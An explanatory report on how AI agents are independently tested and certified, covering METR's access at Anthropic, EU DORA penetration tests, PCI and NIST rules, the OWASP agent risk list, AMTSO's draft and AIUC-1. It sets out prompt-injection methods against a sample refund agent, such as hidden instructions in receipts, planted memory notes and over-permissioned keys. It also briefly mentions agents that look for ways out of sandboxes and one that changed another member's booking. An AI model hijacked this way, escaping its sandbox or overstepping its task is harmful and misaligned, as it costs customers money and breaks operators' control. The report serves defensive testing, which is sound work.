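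METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified, without revealing the information. These terms are better than those METR had at OpenAI in August, and METR may have had to bargain for them. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

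METR is the only evaluator on the highest of three tiers. Evaluators on the middle tier get less access but can also publish without approval. Those on the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, is on the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic itself says evaluators need to be free to publish without prior restriction, so the lowest tier falls short of the company's own standard as well as the Forum's. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

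Anthropic compares the arrangement with the resident examiners in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks have whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He would still rather have the arrangement than not. Six is more than the two resident inspectors required at a nuclear plant, but a plant changes far less from month to month than an AI developer's systems do. Krell advises treating the findings as those of a pilot, which seems right, particularly for any area on which METR reports nothing.

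Anthropic also chose its own evaluators, and experts told Reuters they were concerned that both companies did this. Prothom Alo reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public. This increases Anthropic's commercial interest in favourable reports.

OpenAI's commitment was still a promise in mid-October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed a voluntary White House accord under which they will work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

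## When the law requires an outside tester

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own assessors and agreed the terms with them. By contrast, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 law on the computer security of financial firms, requires some large banks to let testers attack their live systems. The most important of these banks may not use their own staff as testers.

DORA's testing articles do not mention AI agents, but they apply to the computer systems that support a firm's "critical or important functions". If a bank used an agent to help run its payments, the agent would come under the same rules as the payment database. All but the smallest firms must test these systems at least once a year, using "independent parties, whether internal or external". A firm that uses its own staff must give them enough resources and avoid conflicts of interest when designing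 and running the test. The law lists possible methods, including scans, code reviews and penetration tests. FMA's *DORA*, a guidance page from Austria's financial regulator, says these are examples and no firm has to use them all.

Selected firms must also go through a threat-led penetration test, a regulator-supervised red-team exercise in which testers imitate attackers likely to target that firm.

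### Which firms, and which systems

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules for these tests. Regulators should normally select systemically important banks, payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, securities depositories and clearing houses, the leading electronic exchanges and the largest insurers. A regulator can excuse a listed firm if its size or risk doesn't justify the test, and can add others.

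The test takes place at least every three years, though the regulator can ask for it more or less often. It must cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions. *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), Springlex's unofficial copy of the relevant article with the lawmakers' explanatory notes, includes a note that firms should be free to decide which functions to include and how many. The regulator must still approve the choice, and the firm must give written reasons for each critical or important function it leaves out. If a bank used an agent for a service it had not classified as critical or important, the agent might never appear in those written reasons.

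The testers attack live systems. This avoids the drawback of testing on a copy, as IBM Research did with the GitHub assistant, but a mistake can harm customers. The European Commission warns of crashes, damaged systems and lost or exposed data. The bank must assess these risks before the test, and afterwards the testers must remove their tools and securely delete any passwords they obtained. An agent that can move money would need particular care, because a successful hijacking could misdirect a real customer's money.

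### The people involved

The bank first hires a threat-intelligence provider, a team that researches who might attack the bank and how. It looks for staff passwords circulating online, web addresses that imitate the bank's, and information about the bank that criminals are selling, then turns its findings into attack scenarios for the testers to carry out. One company may supply both teams if it keeps their staff separate.

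The defenders are the employees and suppliers who would respond to a real attack, and nobody tells them about the test. The European Commission reasons that staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual, which would distort the result. Inside the bank, only the board and the small control team that manages the test know about it, and they use a code name for it where possible. The regulator assigns a test manager and at least one alternate to follow every stage.

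Because the test is secret, it can show whether staff recognise an attack and act on it. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call responders let an evaluation continue after an alert. An announced test would probably not have revealed this weakness, because the responders would have known that somebody was watching them.

An external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. Together they must have worked on at least five earlier assignments. The required skills include developing attacks on software, tricking staff and breaking into buildings, but language models aren't on the list. A team could meet the conditions without ever having attacked an agent, so a bank that wants its agent tested properly would have to look for that experience itself.

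### One bank's test, from notice to closure

A large bank that the European Central Bank supervises directly might use an agent to review suspicious payments held by its fraud filter. The agent can release the smaller ones. The regulator could then send the bank a letter telling it to carry out a test.

Within three months, the bank must send the regulator a project plan, the name of the person who will lead the control team, and a code name, and say whether it will use internal or external testers. Within six months of the letter, it must also submit the scope, which its board must approve. The bank includes payments in the scope, lists the systems behind them, including the agent, and names the outside companies that run any of them. It also proposes "flags", the targets that the testers will try to reach. One flag is to make the agent release a payment that it should have kept on hold.

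The agent's model runs on a supplier's servers. The payment company in the earlier online shop example could refuse to take part in a test, but European Union law makes refusal harder for suppliers to financial firms. If a supplier's service supports a critical function, its contract must oblige it to cooperate fully in the firm's threat-led tests. If a test could harm the supplier's other customers, the supplier and the bank may agree that the supplier will hire the tester directly, for one test covering several financial firms. That could suit model suppliers, which often serve many banks at once. Because the supplier would then be hiring the people who attack its own systems, the law puts one of the financial firms in charge of directing the test.

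Before the bank signs a contract with its testers, it sends the regulator evidence of their qualifications. The bank can't hire them if the regulator considers them unsuitable.

The intelligence work typically takes about four weeks. The head of the control team then chooses at least three scenarios, at most one of which can be a hypothetical attack not drawn from the intelligence about real attackers. If the intelligence provider found no criminal group likely to try prompt injection on the bank, hijacking the agent could only be included as the hypothetical scenario, and it would have to compete for that place with every other new kind of attack.

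The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, with weekly progress reports. Suppose the testers spend the first five weeks trying to enter the bank's network and fail. The control team may give them a "leg-up", such as an ordinary employee's account, so that they can test the systems inside. The testers then use the account to place hidden instructions in a document that the agent consults, and the agent releases a held payment. Their report must mention the leg-up, because needing an insider's account changes what the finding means.

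If the bank's defenders notice the intrusion, the control team suggests a way to continue without revealing the test, and the regulator's test managers decide whether to accept it. As a last resort, the testers and defenders can finish the exercise together, and the time they spend working together counts towards the 12 weeks.

When the attack phase ends, the bank tells its defenders what happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report. The defenders have ten weeks from the end of the attack phase to write their own, listing which of the testers' actions they detected, with the matching log entries. The two teams also replay the attack within those ten weeks. If the agent's logs had the gaps that Eykholt and colleagues found, the bank could only guess during the replay why the agent released the payment.

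Once the regulator confirms that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to send a summary and a repair plan. For each finding, the plan must give the cause, the proposed fix, who is responsible and when they expect to finish.

If the bank meets every deadline on the last day, the intelligence work takes four weeks and the attack phase lasts the minimum time, the process takes nearly 14 months. Approvals, hiring and detailed planning would add to that. By the time the regulator receives the repair plan, the supplier may have replaced the model that the testers attacked.

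### What the attestation attests

After the test, the regulator gives the bank an attestation confirming that the test met the legal requirements. It must include the dates, the functions in scope, any of these the testers did not test, the suppliers that took part, whether the bank used internal testers, and how many days the attack phase lasted. It also lists the documents the regulator examined.

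The attestation does not have to include the findings, so a bank whose testers reached every flag can receive the same attestation as one whose testers reached none, provided both followed the rules. This suits its purpose, which is to let regulators in other EU countries accept the test without repeating it, but it does not give customers proof that the bank is secure.

One of the required items is also unclear. The attestation must state whether the bank used "Article 5(3), second subparagraph", but Article 5 of the European Commission's regulation has only two paragraphs. The reference is probably left over from an earlier draft. It most likely means the exception, now in Article 7, that lets a bank in exceptional circumstances hire testers who lack some of the required experience. If so, the item is important to anyone relying on the attestation, and regulators should fill it in accordingly.

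The attestation also does not show that the repairs worked, because the bank can receive it based on a plan for repairs it has not yet finished. European Union law requires firms to have internal methods for checking that they have fixed every weakness, but the bank does not have to bring the original testers back, and its next threat-led test may be three years away.

### When a firm's own staff may do it

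Banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly must use external testers for threat-led tests. Other firms may use their own staff if the regulator approves and finds that the firm has dedicated enough resources and avoided conflicts of interest. The threat intelligence provider must still come from outside the firm.

The European Commission adds that an internal team needs a leader and at least two other members. All must have worked for the previous 12 months for the firm or for a company in its group that provides its computer services. This presumably stops a firm from putting consultants on its payroll for a few weeks and calling them internal. The firm must also ensure that moving staff to the test does not weaken its everyday defences.

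Even then, every third test must use external testers. A test by a mixed team of insiders and outsiders counts as internal, so a firm can't satisfy the rule by adding one consultant to its own team. But with one test every three years, a firm that otherwise relies on its own staff might have a fully external test only once in nine years. In that time, an agent could go through many versions of its model and most of its tools without an outside team running a threat-led test on any of them. The yearly tests fill part of the gap, but internal staff may do those too.

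### "Independent" in the US catalogue and the card rules

NIST, the US government's standards body, publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems. Control CA-8 covers penetration testing, and an optional addition, CA-8(1), calls for an independent tester or team. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, which reproduces the catalogue, defines independence as freedom from "perceived or actual conflicts of interest" in the development, operation or management of the system under test. This is a demanding definition, because an impartial tester can still fail it by appearing to have a conflict. CA-8(1) does not always apply, however. The copy of the catalogue at Open Security Architecture marks it as a requirement for high-impact systems, and under the basic control, an organisation decides how independent its testers should be by assessing the risk.

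Companies that handle payment cards follow different rules that the card industry wrote, which usually bind them by contract, not by law. Under requirement 11.4 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), they must arrange penetration tests from inside and outside their networks at least every 12 months and after any significant change. The tester can be a qualified employee or an outside firm but must have "organizational independence", which the Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) defines as being organisationally separate from the management of the target systems. A firm that carries out a company's overall card-security assessment can't also run its penetration test if the firm helped to install, maintain or support those systems.

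The same person can qualify as a tester under one of these definitions and not under another. Suppose a bank's security engineer works in a separate team from the one that runs the payment agent, but both teams report to the same director. The engineer could probably test the agent under the card rules, depending on how strictly the assessor reads "separate". Under CA-8(1), somebody could reasonably perceive a conflict of interest, since the director who manages the agent also decides the engineer's pay. Under DORA, the answer would depend on the bank's size and on whether the regulator thought the bank had dealt with the conflict.

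CA-8(1) would probably exclude an outside firm that installed the agent a year ago, because the firm took part in developing the system. The firm might not fall under the European Commission's ban on intelligence staff who also defend the bank, or its related rule for testers, because both cover only work done at the same time as the test. A regulator could still object that the firm was unsuitable.

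All three sets of rules focus on the tester's connection to the system. They do less to counter a tester's interest in being invited back by the client, which METR had at OpenAI. DORA limits this interest the most, because the regulator checks the testers before the bank hires them and later receives a summary of their findings.

### What the card rules require beyond independence

The card rules do not mention agents either, but they may be the most likely to apply to the online shop's refund agent. If the agent or its tools can affect the systems that hold card data, the required test may have to cover those tools. The shop could use its own staff for the test if they were qualified and independent enough, and it would not need a regulator's approval.

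For an agent, the requirement to test again after a significant change matters more than the regular testing schedule. The PCI Security Standards Council lets each company decide what counts as significant, but suggests that a change may qualify if it could affect the network's security or give access to card data. A new model version in the refund agent could have either effect even if nobody changes the shop's code. A company that counts only server changes would miss this, so its definition should include model and tool changes.

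Companies that isolate their card systems from the rest of the network must also test that isolation every year and after any change to it. The tests must cover every method of separation in use and confirm that the card systems are cut off from all out-of-scope systems. A similar rule would have required OpenAI to test the isolation of its sandboxes after it rebuilt the package server in July 2026.

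The PCI Security Standards Council also requires companies to repeat the test after fixing the weaknesses it found, which is stricter than letting them check the fixes internally. The Council doesn't treat a penetration test as something a company passes or fails. It considers the best outcome to be a list of faults the company did not know about, and says a test that finds nothing is "typically indicative of shortcomings of the penetration tester". This is a useful warning for anyone who receives a clean report on an agent. As a general rule, though, it could encourage testers to fill their reports with trivial faults to show they worked hard, and even a thorough second test of a small, well-repaired system may find very little.

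### Rules written for AI

DORA applies to financial firms, so it affects an AI developer only when the developer supplies one. Most of the rules and promises specific to developers of the most advanced models do not require anyone to attack the infrastructure their agents run on. In their published safety frameworks, Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to using outside evaluators "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". These phrases, which Charnock and colleagues collected, let each developer decide when to use outside evaluators.

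The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further by requiring its signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". This clause is about the model, so the usual remote testing could satisfy it. Such testing could show that a model tends to look for ways out of a sandbox, but not whether the developer's own sandboxes would contain it.

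Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the relevant section of the law. Under that section, a developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The auditor therefore checks whether the developer has met its legal duties and probably, in part, its own written commitments. If a developer committed in its framework to regular outside tests of its sandboxes, the auditor could check whether they took place. If the framework didn't cover sandboxes, the auditor might have no requirement to check them against. The law's advantage over voluntarily inviting testers is that the developer can't skip a year because it disliked the last report, although it still hires the auditor.

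California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would make auditors enrol with the state before carrying out AI audits that state law requires, which might help buyers check who they are dealing with. It would not itself oblige any developer to have its agent infrastructure tested, so its effect would depend on other laws that call for audits.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it and have agreed to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. An auditor might examine agent infrastructure or only review how the company follows its own procedures, so customers should ask each company which systems its auditor examined and whether the auditor tried to break into any of them.

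## Standards for testing agents

DORA and the card rules leave most decisions about method to the testers, who rely on published guides. The best-established guide dates from 2008. The newer ones cover AI agents and consist of a list of risks, an early draft, some plans and a framework from one company's laboratory. They give assessors plenty of advice on what to look for and how to record it, but many tests still have no agreed threshold for passing.

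### The 2008 guide

NIST SP 800-115, the guide by Scarfone and colleagues, divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Planning, including the scope and rules of engagement, also applies to agents. So does the option of stopping when one more step would cause damage. For the refund agent, testers might stop just before a real payment leaves the shop's account.

In the discovery phase, the testers list the machines, services and software versions they find, then compare them with databases of known flaws. For an agent, they also have to list its tools, credentials and memory, and every source of text it reads. The databases still help with the ordinary software underneath, but they don't cover how the model will respond to this shop's instructions. Testing from outside the network is also harder to separate from testing inside it. A customer is outside, but the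 shop itself sends her receipt through the firewall to the model.

The attack phase fits agents least well. Scarfone and colleagues define testing as comparing actual with expected behaviour under specified conditions. A successful attack confirms a flaw, and if an attack proves impossible, the tester tries another. This works for a login page that always gives the same response to the same request. But if a prompt injection works one time in ten, a tester who tries it once has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and one who tries it ten times has a 35 per cent chance. One success still proves the flaw exists, but testers also have to report how many attempts they made, or nobody can tell whether a repair reduced the rate or the retest was lucky.

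Judging an agent's behaviour is also difficult, because nobody has written down what it should do with every possible message. A shop that uses an agent can instead list outcomes that must never happen, such as a customer getting back more than she paid. Testers need to clear the agent's memory between attempts, because even a failed attack may leave a note there that changes the agent's response to the next one.

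Reporting runs alongside the other phases. For an agent, the final report should also record the model version, settings and standing instructions, because the results may not hold if any of these change.

### OWASP's ten risks and one agent

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common flaws in web applications, published a similar list for agents in December 2025. It reports that more than 100 specialists contributed, and calls the list a starting point for reducing risk. The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), gives the ten risks codes from ASI01 to ASI10. Most of these risks can be turned into tests of the refund agent.

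ASI01, agent goal hijack, covers hidden instructions that redirect an agent. The testers would submit receipts containing hidden instructions to pay a larger sum or pay somebody else. They would count how often the payment service recorded a wrong payment, since the agent's reply may not reveal it.

ASI02, tool misuse, concerns harm done with a tool that the agent is allowed to use. Testers could try to get two £40 refunds for the same kettle. They can test for ASI03, identity and privilege abuse, without talking to the agent. They take the agent's payment key and find out what else the key can do. If the key can also pay suppliers, the shop has a problem even if the model behaves well.

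For ASI05, unexpected code execution, the testers would check whether an attached file can make the receipt script run a customer's code. For ASI06, memory and context poisoning, a tester would falsely tell the agent that a customer has a standing arrangement for instant refunds. The tester would then ask for a refund in a new conversation and see whether the agent relies on that claim.

To test ASI09, human-agent trust exploitation, the testers could mix a few misleading refund requests with genuine ones and see which ones staff approve. ASI10, rogue agents, needs no attacker. To test for it, they could block the normal route to a refund and watch what the agent does, as ZwillGen does in some of its tests. ASI07 covers insecure messages between agents, and ASI08 covers errors that spread through automated systems. Both matter less to a shop with one agent, but the scope should list them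 as untested.

The categories overlap. If a doctored receipt makes the agent pay twice using a key with too many permissions, the finding belongs under ASI01, ASI02 and ASI03, so a claim to have passed eight of the ten would mean little. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real incident for only six of the risks in their announcement, though they say none is theoretical. The two risks that mostly involve several agents are among the other four, so testers have less evidence to use when designing those tests. A buyer also can't tell from a list of risks how hard the testers tried on each one.

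### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, but the NIST work most relevant to assessors is a planned set of overlays for SP 800-53. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls that includes CA-8 on penetration testing. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance, which NIST produces by tailoring a standard selection to a particular use. An agent overlay could, for example, add prompt injection to what a penetration test must cover.

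NIST proposed separate overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents. The division makes sense because one agent's output can become another's instructions. If a shop used one agent to read messages and another to pay refunds, the second would need a way to check the first one's output.

In late August 2026, NIST still listed both agent overlays as proposed use cases. It had published an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as fraud scoring. For now, assessors who want a NIST control list for agents therefore have to adapt the general catalogue.

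NIST intends the overlays to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. They would clearly cover a hijacked agent that leaks customers' addresses. It is less clear how they would treat an agent that oversteps without an attacker, like the gym assistant that moved another member's waitlist place, though changing someone else's booking could count as an integrity failure. The finished overlays will probably help auditors more than penetration testers, because they will list the controls a system should have, and testers will still have to work out how to attack it.

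### AMTSO's draft for security products

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) brings together companies that make security software and laboratories that test it. In June, AMTSO issued a draft (version 0.1) of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) for review. The draft covers products marketed as protecting agents, such as a filter the shop might buy to check each tool call before it goes through.

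AMTSO leaves out five subjects:

- a model's alignment, truthfulness or resistance to jailbreaks, considered on its own;
- attacks on a model's training, if the test involves no agent behaviour;
- conventional tests of computers, networks, email and websites, unless they form part of a product's claim to protect agents;
- attacks that make AI services unavailable;
- general audits of compliance with AI governance rules.

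The draft also leaves infrastructure hardening out of its scope. A tester following it would have no reason to look for the open internet connections that the IBM team found in two sandboxes, unless the product claimed to control them.

Several of AMTSO's recommendations are nonetheless useful for testing an agent itself. Testers should first run each attack with the product switched off to confirm that it does harm. If it does no harm, they can't count it as one the product missed. AMTSO suggests repeating this check after the test, in case an update to the model or a tool has changed the result.

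AMTSO also separates attacks that the product prevented from those it detected but did not prevent, those the model refused by itself, and those that succeeded. A product gets no credit for the model's refusals. Suppose that, of 100 attacks made while the shop's filter is on, the model refuses 70 by itself, the filter stops 20, and 10 succeed. The vendor might advertise 90 per cent protection, but the filter stopped only 20 of the 30 attacks that the model did not refuse. More attacks would succeed if the shop switched to a model that refused fewer of them.

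A product gets credit for stopping harm at any stage. Blocking the wrong payment counts as prevention even if the hidden instruction reached the model, but an alert after the money has gone does not. This suits the shop, which cares more about protecting its money than about what the model read.

Where results vary, AMTSO wants testers to repeat each attack and publish the spread of outcomes, with margins of error where possible, but it does not set a number of repetitions. Testers should normally reset the conversation, memory, files and test database between runs. When they test memory itself, they should keep the relevant data and describe what they kept. They should also test with legitimate work that looks suspicious and report false alarms separately. The refund agent's tests could include a customer whose larger refund a manager really had approved.

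One weakness is that testers judge a product by its own claims. If a filter does not claim to read images, it loses no points for missing a hidden line in a photographed receipt. This is fair to the vendor but could mislead a buyer who sees only the score. AMTSO asks for the report to include the claimed scope, which helps buyers who read beyond the score. Several contributors work for companies that sell security products and have an interest in lenient rules, although the rule on model refusals will lower vendors' scores.

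AMTSO says some attacks need more pilot testing before anyone can set stable scoring rules, including attacks that spread between agents and complex attacks through the tools an agent installs. For now, it recommends using only two agents in cross-agent tests and treating memory tests as possible supplements. It also has not settled how to weight severity. Testers may give all scenarios equal weight, so a leaked address could count as much as an emptied account.

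### Four layers of evidence

AMTSO prefers observable evidence to a vendor's assurances, but the kind of evidence testers need depends on which part of the agent they are testing. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into four layers and argue that testers should use the method that produces sufficient evidence for each layer with the fewest resources. The team, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, built the free testing tool AI-Infra-Guard around this idea.

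The lowest layer is infrastructure, the servers and consoles that the agent runs on. Here the tool contacts a server, identifies the software and, if possible, its version, then checks 1,443 fixed rules covering 75 AI-related products. For some rules, it requests a private settings file and reports a flaw only if the server returns it. These checks are quick and repeatable, and using a language model would make them more expensive and less consistent.

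Fixed rules work badly on the second layer, tool servers and add-ons, because a flaw there may look like normal code to anyone who doesn't know what the tool is for. AI-Infra-Guard has a language model read the code and trace whether outside input can reach a dangerous operation. The model also checks tool descriptions, which an agent's model normally trusts, for hidden instructions. The auditing model can itself be vulnerable to prompt injection, so Yang and colleagues instruct it to treat everything it reads as data and restrict which files it can open. The auditing model's main failing is that it reports too much, and a large part of each prompt lists what it should not report.

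At the third layer, the deployed agent, testers may have no access to the code and can only talk to the agent. AI-Infra-Guard uses an attacking agent that adapts to each reply. Where possible, it uses markers to confirm flaws. For example, it asks the target to fetch a page and records a flaw only if the reply contains a secret word from that page. Evidence that a customer can see someone else's data is weaker, because it takes context to judge whether the customer was entitled to see it.

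The fourth layer is the model, which the tool tests with harmful requests disguised in many ways, drawn from a collection of about 7,200. A second model judges the replies. The tool reports an attack success rate because a model that refuses one request may still comply with the next.

The last two layers are not fully separate. To save money, AI-Infra-Guard stops testing a deployed agent for a type of flaw once it has confirmed one instance, so it cannot report how often the attack works. CAISI's repeated attacks showed that hijacking an agent depends partly on chance, so the refund agent needs repeated trials as a whole system, including its tools. AI-Infra-Guard's hijacking test also pastes a planted instruction into the chat as a pretend document, so it does not show how the agent would respond to one in a real receipt that it opened with its own script.

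### What the framework's results support

Yang and colleagues report effectiveness only for their skill scanner, which checks the add-on packages that give agents new abilities. They ran it with nine language models and ranked the models by a score that combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alarms that were correct. All nine caught at least 94 per cent of the malicious skills. The share of harmless skills wrongly flagged varied much more, from 1.2 per cent with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.7 per cent with GPT 5.5.

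They conclude that a better underlying model improves detection. The ranking supports this poorly, because GPT 5.5, one of the more capable models in the group, came last. The differences are also small. The published percentages are consistent with a test of about 390 malicious and 166 harmless skills, roughly a tenth of the 5,520 cases in their benchmark, which would mean the top two models differ by one false alarm.

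About 70 per cent of the skills in such a test would be malicious, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. If 1 in 100 skills in a marketplace were malicious, the top-ranked model would raise six or seven false alarms for each malicious skill it caught.

Yang and colleagues also claim near-zero false alarms for the fixed rules, at least for the patterns those rules encode, but give no measurements. The claim is hard to reconcile with Scarfone and colleagues' warning about scanners. AI-Infra-Guard probably raises some false alarms, because 87 of its rules report a flaw whenever they recognise a product, whatever its version. Its developers grade findings by confidence, so users can check the doubtful ones first.

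Yang and colleagues did not test their main idea, matching the method to the layer. A test would have required using the wrong method on some layer and comparing the results. The skill scanner starts with a simple pattern search, so running that search alone would have been an easy way to measure how much the language model added. The idea is still convincing for clear cases, since no fixed rule could determine whether a receipt will hijack an agent. It is less helpful for attacks that cross layers, like CAISI's on ChatGPT agent. Yang and colleagues leave it to future work to use findings from one layer to guide tests of another.

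### A one-page scope for the refund agent

The scope below combines these documents. The testers would work on a copy of the shop's system, with invented customers and a payment service in test mode, after comparing the copy's settings with the live system's. They would act as a stranger on the internet, a dishonest customer, and anyone else who can write text the agent reads, such as a product reviewer. The shop would fix the dates, model version and standing instructions in advance.

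Unmarked lines have yes-or-no answers, so the shop can specify the answer it requires. Lines marked with a dagger (†) have no agreed passing score. Testers can report what they find on those lines, but these documents do not establish how many attempts testers should make, how long they should spend or what failure rate the shop should accept.

| Component | Question | Method | Evidence expected |
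|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed services | Can a stranger reach a private server or file, or software with a known flaw? | Scan with fixed rules, then confirm each result by hand | Address, version and the server's response |
| Sandbox | Can a script inside reach the internet, other customers' files or internal systems? | Review the settings and try connections from inside | Record of every connection tried and its result |
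| Tool servers | Does each tool check the order, the customer and the total refunded? | Read the code and call the tools directly, without the model | Relevant code and the payment service's responses |
| Credentials | Can any key do more than the agent's task requires? | Compare permissions with the task, then try each key | List of permissions and the results of trying them |
| Add-ons and tool descriptions † | Could hidden instructions or a later change steer the agent? | Analyse code and text, then alter a description on the copy | The suspect passage, and any alert or block |
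| Model and instructions † | How often does planted text cause a wrong payment? | Repeat known attacks and new ones written for this agent | Attempts and successes for each attack, with payment records |
| Memory † | Can a false note from one conversation change a later refund? | Plant a note, start a new conversation and ask for a refund | The stored note and the later payment decision |
| Approval step † | Do staff see the real request and reject misleading ones? | Mix misleading requests with genuine ones | Screens shown and decisions made |
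| Blocked route † | Does the agent stop or ask when it can't proceed? | Block the normal route, repeatedly | Full record of tool calls |
| Added filter, if any † | What does it stop that the model would not refuse? | Run attacks and ordinary requests with it off and on | Outcomes by type, with false alarms separate |
| Logs | Do they record every action, safe from the agent's own account? | Carry out a known list of actions, then try to edit the log | Each action matched to an entry, and the result of the edit |
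| Stop switch | Does it halt queued payments and withdraw credentials? | Press it while payments are waiting | Payment and login records afterwards |
| Whole system † | Can minor flaws combine into an unauthorised refund? | Penetration test by people who see all the other findings | Each step of the route, with proof |

Without the model supplier's consent, the testers would leave its servers out of the assessment and should list them in the report as untested. If the supplier replaced the model partway through, the testers would have to restart every test that depends on the model's behaviour, because combining results from two versions does not give an accurate rate for either.

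## Certificates: AIUC-1 and the Delve allegations

A shop that buys its refund agent from a supplier may be unable to test it this way. Few suppliers would let every customer attack the product, and a small shop could not pay for the work. Instead, the supplier usually commissions one audit and shows the resulting certificate or report to all its customers. How useful that document is depends on what the auditor examined, and the most common kinds of certificate and report don't cover whether an outsider can hijack the agent.

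### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

SOC 2 is a common report on the controls of a service provider, such as a software supplier. Controls are the measures a company takes to protect its systems and data. An accounting firm writes the report under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed at one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Suppose the supplier requires a manager to review everyone's access to the payment system each quarter. For a Type 1 report, the auditor would check that the rule exists and would work if people followed it. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would also ask for records of the reviews and might find that the manager had skipped one.

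The supplier chooses much of the scope of a SOC 2 audit. It describes the system the auditor will examine and writes the controls the auditor will test. Security is the only required subject, and the supplier decides whether to add others, such as privacy. It could leave a new refund agent out of the description. Even if it included the agent, the audit would not normally cover prompt injection. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* places risks specific to agents outside the scope of SOC 2.

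Companies often advertise that they are "SOC 2 certified", but SOC 2 produces an auditor's opinion, which can include reservations. A Type 2 report also lists the tests that failed. Customers learn about the reservations and failed tests only if they obtain and read the report.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation governs its use of AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit in which auditors first review the documents and the design of the system, then check whether the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a client note from the certification body LRQA, lists business context, policy and objectives among the things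 an auditor usually reviews.

An ISO 42001 auditor might confirm that a supplier had identified prompt injection as a risk and made somebody responsible for it, but would not have to test the agent with an attack such as a doctored receipt. A supplier could therefore hold a valid certificate for its management system while customers were hijacking its agent.

### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for the agents themselves. In July 2026 it sent the standard's requirements to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, with its *Response to Consultation*.

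The July release has 51 requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. They include keeping one customer's data from reaching another and telling people they are dealing with an AI system. For each requirement, AIUC lists controls a company should have and others it may add.

For the refund agent, the most important requirement covers unsafe tool calls. The supplier should restrict the agent to approved tools, check the details of each call before carrying it out, cap transactions and log every call. If the supplier did this well, a dishonest customer could not get more than the cap, whatever she hid in her receipt.

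Several other protections are optional:

- approval by a person before the agent takes a sensitive action;
- an alert that sends high-risk outputs to a person for review;
- a way for users to pause or stop the agent;
- a sandbox for code that the agent runs;
- logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

Some flexibility is reasonable, because an agent that never runs code doesn't need a code sandbox. But the IBM team put sandboxing first among the controls it recommended for any agent, and the refund agent runs a script on every receipt. A buyer therefore needs to know which options the supplier chose, and she can't learn that from the certificate alone.

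### Who tests, and what they repeat

For AIUC-1, an outside auditor examines the supplier's controls, and AIUC tests the agent by attacking it. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that became a fully accredited AIUC-1 auditor in November, says that auditors review production code, configuration and logs. AIUC's tests use thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, according to Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to carry out the audits. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate.

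The full assessment takes place once a year, but outside testers must repeat six kinds of test at least every three months. They try to manipulate the agent with hostile input, and check for harmful answers, answers outside its purpose, invented facts, unauthorised tool calls, and any other risks the supplier has identified for its product. The payment card industry's rules require a penetration test only once a year.

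The quarterly tests mostly cover the agent's behaviour. If an engineer gave the agent's payment key wider permissions a month after the audit, the next quarterly test might miss the change, because the agent would behave as before until somebody exploited the key. AIUC expects suppliers to review access every quarter themselves, but the outside auditor may not check access again until the following year.

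A supplier may also change models between tests. It must decide which changes need internal approval, including a change of model, and test them itself. The July requirements do not call for an outside test before the new model goes live, so customers could rely on the old model's results for up to three months. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that banks should reassess the affected parts of a system when its model changes. Adding the same rule to AIUC-1 would be sensible.

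Dividing the work between an auditor and AIUC also makes it easier to miss a combined attack like CAISI's on ChatGPT agent. AIUC sees both sets of results and could look for minor findings that add up to a serious one, but its requirements make it optional to combine hostile testing of the agent with a broader penetration test.

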